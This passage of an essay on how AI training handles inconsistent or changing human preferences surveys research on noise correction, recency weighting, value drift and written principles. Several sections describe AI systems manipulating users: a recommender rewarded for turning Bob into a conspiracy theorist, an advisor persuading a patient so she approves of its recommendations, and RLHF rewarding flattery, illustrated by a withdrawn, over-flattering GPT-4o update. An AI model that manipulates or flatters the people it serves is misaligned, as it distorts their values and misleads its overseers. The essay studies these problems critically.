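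None of these methods can show that her values don't rank the patients. The distributional method comes closest because it can give two options wide, overlapping ranges, but careless answers could produce the same ranges.

### How other patients affect the score

Hidden context can also make standard training's ranking of two options depend on which other options are in the survey. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, the fitted scores rank options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

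Suppose the woman uses the weighting that stresses benefit on three days in five and the one that stresses need on the other two. The survey also includes patient C, who would gain eight years and has waited five. On benefit days she ranks A first, then B, then C. On need days she ranks B first, then C, then A. She therefore chooses A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but she always chooses B over C. On average, she chooses B in 70% of its comparisons and A in 60%, so the fitted scores put B above A. Without C in the survey, A would have come first.

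The scores also don't reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that asks students whether they want to see information about a grant for low-income students. Most of its users are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, even though a few students badly need it. A rule that counted strength of feeling would avoid this, but they warn that deferring to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

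They also show that the scores from standard training normally put the options in the right order of average value if the hidden influences vary in the same way for every option. Simple slips might roughly meet this condition, but a mood that makes long waits seem worse would not, because it favours some patients over others.

A rater's beliefs about the AI system can be hidden context too. Dandekar and colleagues found in simulations that training usually worked best when raters' beliefs about a system's abilities were close to what it could do after training. Raters can hardly know those abilities in advance, and two raters with the same values may guess differently.

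### When the assumption is wrong

Suppose the woman attends ten sessions and chooses A in the first six and B in the last four. Standard training gives A a lead of 0.41. Correcting for 20% random flips raises that lead to 0.69. Weighting recent choices more heavily, with a discount of 0.7 per session, gives B a lead of 1.28.

If she met people on dialysis after the sixth session and changed her mind, recency weighting is the right method, and the noise correction has increased the system's confidence in a view she has given up. But if she got bored after that session and started choosing whoever had waited longer to avoid reading the rest of the description, recency weighting would discard most of her careful answers and treat a shortcut as her considered view. Keswani and colleagues conclude that different causes of change call for different training methods, but choices alone seldom reveal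 the cause.

The researchers tested their methods under conditions that matched the methods' assumptions. Chowdhury and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the preferences in a dataset of film reviews. Their method scored 0.99 on average, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO. Son and colleagues simulated drift, for instance by gradually replacing American survey opinions with German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Recency weighting predicted the latest preferences better than standard methods, by up to 20 percentage points when the change was large and recent, and did no worse when nothing changed. But the simulations treated the latest preferences as correct and did not include rater fatigue.

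The assumption of random flips also fits real reversals poorly, because people reverse themselves far more often on close choices. If a developer corrects every pair for a flip rate of 10%, an easy pair on which people chose A 99% of the time gets a corrected probability of (0.99 − 0.1)/0.8, or 111%. No scores can produce a probability above 100%, so A's lead in score keeps growing until some other limit in the training stops it.

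### When the system can change its user

These methods all take people's answers as given. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when an AI system can affect the values it is supposed to serve. In their model, the reward for an action depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change that state as well as the outside world.

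In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes them and would score them −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them +100. Suppose doing nothing scores zero. If the system adds up Bob's score each time, showing him conspiracy theories three times gives −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so the system scores higher by changing what he likes than by leaving him alone.

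Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of serving someone like Bob. The third column shows what each definition implies if he starts with his original views.

| Definition | Whose evaluation counts | Effect on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each moment | Converts him, given three or more rounds | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Converts him, even in one round | Ignores every earlier objection |
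| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep an existing conspiracy theorist as he is |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Does not count improvements the system could bring about |
| Constrained real-time | Bob at each moment, but the system must not alter how he develops | Leaves him alone | May rule out almost any useful action |
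| Myopic | Bob now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Misses delayed harm, such as lost trust after clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of Bob that the developer considers correct | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of Bob he could become | Leaves him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the real-time definition, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. RLHF for chatbots resembles the final definition, because a rater judges a reply after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled him. These comparisons depend on simplifications. The real-time definition also adds the −100 from one of Bob's selves to the +100 from another, which assumes a common scale for different selves, as Pettigrew's weighted totals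 do.

Even the initial definition can reward a system for changing what someone wants. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this would change what he wants.

The model provides no way to tell which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. If the system were teaching Bob to love music that bored him at first, many people would want it to continue.

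Suppose a system advises the woman in the kidney case and receives a reward whenever she approves of its recommendation. While she is torn, she will often disapprove. If the system persuaded her that only years of life matter, she would approve almost every time. Her answers would also become more consistent, so a developer who judged the data by its consistency would think it had improved.

A person's preferences can also change because she is learning what she likes. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Lawrence Chan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Siddhartha Srinivasa and Anca Dragan modelled a robot that helps someone choose between slot machines. She sees the payouts, but the robot sees only which machines she plays. If it assumed that every play showed what she prefers, it would mistake her early experiments for settled tastes. The researchers found that the people who do best on their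 own are not always the easiest to help. For example, someone who stays with a machine after a win and leaves it after a loss may play badly, but the robot can infer from each move what the last play paid. Averaging away her reversals would discard that information.

### AI advice and moral judgments

Recent experiments suggest that chatbots can shift moral judgments. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas. A week later, the participants discussed the same dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences, then judged them again. Each group became more inclined to judge the way its chatbot had argued. The groups differed by about 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations immediately afterwards, and by 0.5 to 0.7 two weeks later.

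The researchers infer that people had internalised the arguments. But the dilemmas were the same each time, so some participants may have remembered what they decided after the discussion. New dilemmas at the end would have been a better test.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were. A chatbot then tried to change some of their ratings, arguing for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Average ratings of the acts it defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts it condemned rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of other acts, which people discussed with a neutral chatbot, hardly changed.

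Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, random error could have produced a similar pattern. Extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time, even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose these ratings averaged about 6 and were only as reliable as those in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemma experiment, where the correlation was 0.66. Without any persuasion, acts that started at 7.5 would then average about 7.0 the second time, and acts that started at 3.2 would average about 4.2. Ratings given minutes apart are probably more reliable than that. The neutral conversations do not rule out random error, because they covered high and low ratings together. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out, but a neutral conversation about acts with equally extreme ratings would have been a simpler test.

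*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma influenced people whether or not it gave a reason. The researchers suggest that people find dilemmas burdensome and welcome any advice that relieves the burden. They also describe the advice as arbitrary, since the chatbot may recommend either option. If it is arbitrary, the advice could lead people to reverse their answers for reasons unrelated to their values.

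Feedback from people who use chatbots may therefore partly reflect the chatbots' influence on them. Giving more weight to recent answers would make this worse, because AI systems have had the most chance to affect those answers.

### Aiming at something other than preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences do not capture what people value, partly because some values cannot be measured on a common scale. They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects could agree on even if their preferences differ.

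A system that advises on who gets a kidney would then be more like a hospital official than a copy of the woman. Its norms might require it to ignore the order of the list, give reasons, and follow published criteria. Where those criteria do not rank the patients, it could be required to draw lots or refer the case to a committee. This seems to be an advantage over a score learned from choices.

But people still have to agree on the norms, and retests of moral questionnaires suggest that they may be nearly as inconsistent about general rules as about specific cases. Even if people agreed on broad norms, they might not have decided how much a year of waiting should count, so the old disagreement would return when someone wrote the criteria.

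Developers could also ask people directly about their reasons or values. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried this with 500 Americans in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A chatbot interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to in a difficult conversation, such as one about abortion. Participants then judged which of the resulting values was wiser for that situation. A developer who asked the woman for her reasons could learn that she distrusts the survival forecasts, which her choices alone would not show. But many of the people Hall and colleagues tested gave reasons for opinions they had never expressed, and the chatbot's questions may also shape the answers. Researchers could repeat the interviews with a different interviewer and see whether people describe the same values.

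### What developers use now

Leading developers now rely partly on written principles and on feedback from AI systems. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early version, in which a language model criticised and revised its own replies according to a short list of principles, then judged which of two replies followed them better. Those judgments replaced human comparisons of harmfulness, but people still compared replies for helpfulness. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude that is much longer and explains the reasons behind its principles. Claude uses it to generate training examples and to rank possible replies.

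OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. In December 2024 it described "deliberative alignment", in which a model learns the text of its safety rules and reasons about them before it replies. Another model with the same rules grades the result.

People still write the principles, decide what to do when principles conflict, and check whether the AI grader applies them sensibly. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, and those votes could be as unstable as any other survey answer. Developers also still use human comparisons and user ratings, but they do not publish enough about their training to show how much these count.

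User ratings can cause the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

AI graders are not perfectly consistent either. Wu had fifteen language models choose between two replies, then told them, without pressing them, that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected him, but the other six accepted the false report between 4% and 33% of the time. When he described their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, most models did so about nine times out of ten. A grader inside a training system normally faces no such pressure, and a developer can ask it the same question a hundred times at little cost. But if the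 written principles do not settle a case, a consistent grader will favour one side every time, and its answers will not show that the principles left the case open.

### The case for present methods

A developer can reasonably argue that most of this matters only for hard cases. Many comparisons are between a good reply and a bad one, like the easy pairs in the kidney surveys. Ghafouri and colleagues criticize RLHF but accept that its assumptions plausibly hold for many tasks where one reply is clearly better.

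Training can also work despite considerable random error in the preferences. Wu trained two reward models on Anthropic's human comparisons after randomly swapping some of the preferences. The average gap between the scores of better and worse replies halved when about 16% were swapped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Even with 30% swapped, the smaller model still picked the preferred reply more than 61% of the time. Because accuracy fell so slowly, a developer who checked nothing else could miss the damage. Wu also used the models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. The more preferences were swapped, the less the picks improved on a random reply, but the models' own scores kept rising.

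Reversing every one of the closest pairs, as Wu did, caused the most harm. This seems worrying because people waver most on close calls, but someone who was torn would reverse only about half of these pairs, which would weaken the signal from her choices without reversing it.

Asking the same question repeatedly is also expensive. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given quality grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the share of answers that random error flips. If that share is 20%, a developer needs about 2,780 comparisons to match 1,000 error-free ones. Asking about each pair three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to 10.4%. The developer needs only about 1,590 pairs, but has to pay for about 4,780 answers. If new pairs cost nothing to produce, asking about more pairs once each is cheaper.

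That argument applies only to random error. A developer cannot learn from new pairs that the woman changed her mind on Wednesday, or that her answer depends on the order of the list. New pairs also cannot show how often people reverse themselves, a rate the noise correction requires. Chowdhury and colleagues assume this rate in their proofs and choose it in practice by testing which value works best.

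There is limited evidence that better treatment of inconsistent answers improves the trained model. Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, assuming a flip rate of 10%. It improved a seven-billion-parameter language model's win rate by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. An older correction, which makes the model less confident in every recorded preference, improved it by 39%, so correcting for inconsistent answers can be worse than not correcting for them.

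Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on a mixture of data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training. A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. The better version of the distributional method cut this to 13% when it ranked replies by their lowest likely scores, and its judgments of helpfulness were almost as accurate. Without that cautious ranking, it did worse than the standard model.

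Neither experiment asked the same people the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues' filtering changed the majority's verdict on some requests, but the new verdicts were not necessarily better. A direct test would be to train one model on single answers and another on an equally expensive set that included repeats, then ask the raters a month later which model's replies they preferred.

Developers could spend most of their budget on new comparisons, then ask the same people to repeat a few hundred of them a week later with the options in a different order. They could then measure how often people reverse their answers on easy and hard pairs separately, and find questions where reversals are so common that developers should write a rule or let the system decline to choose.
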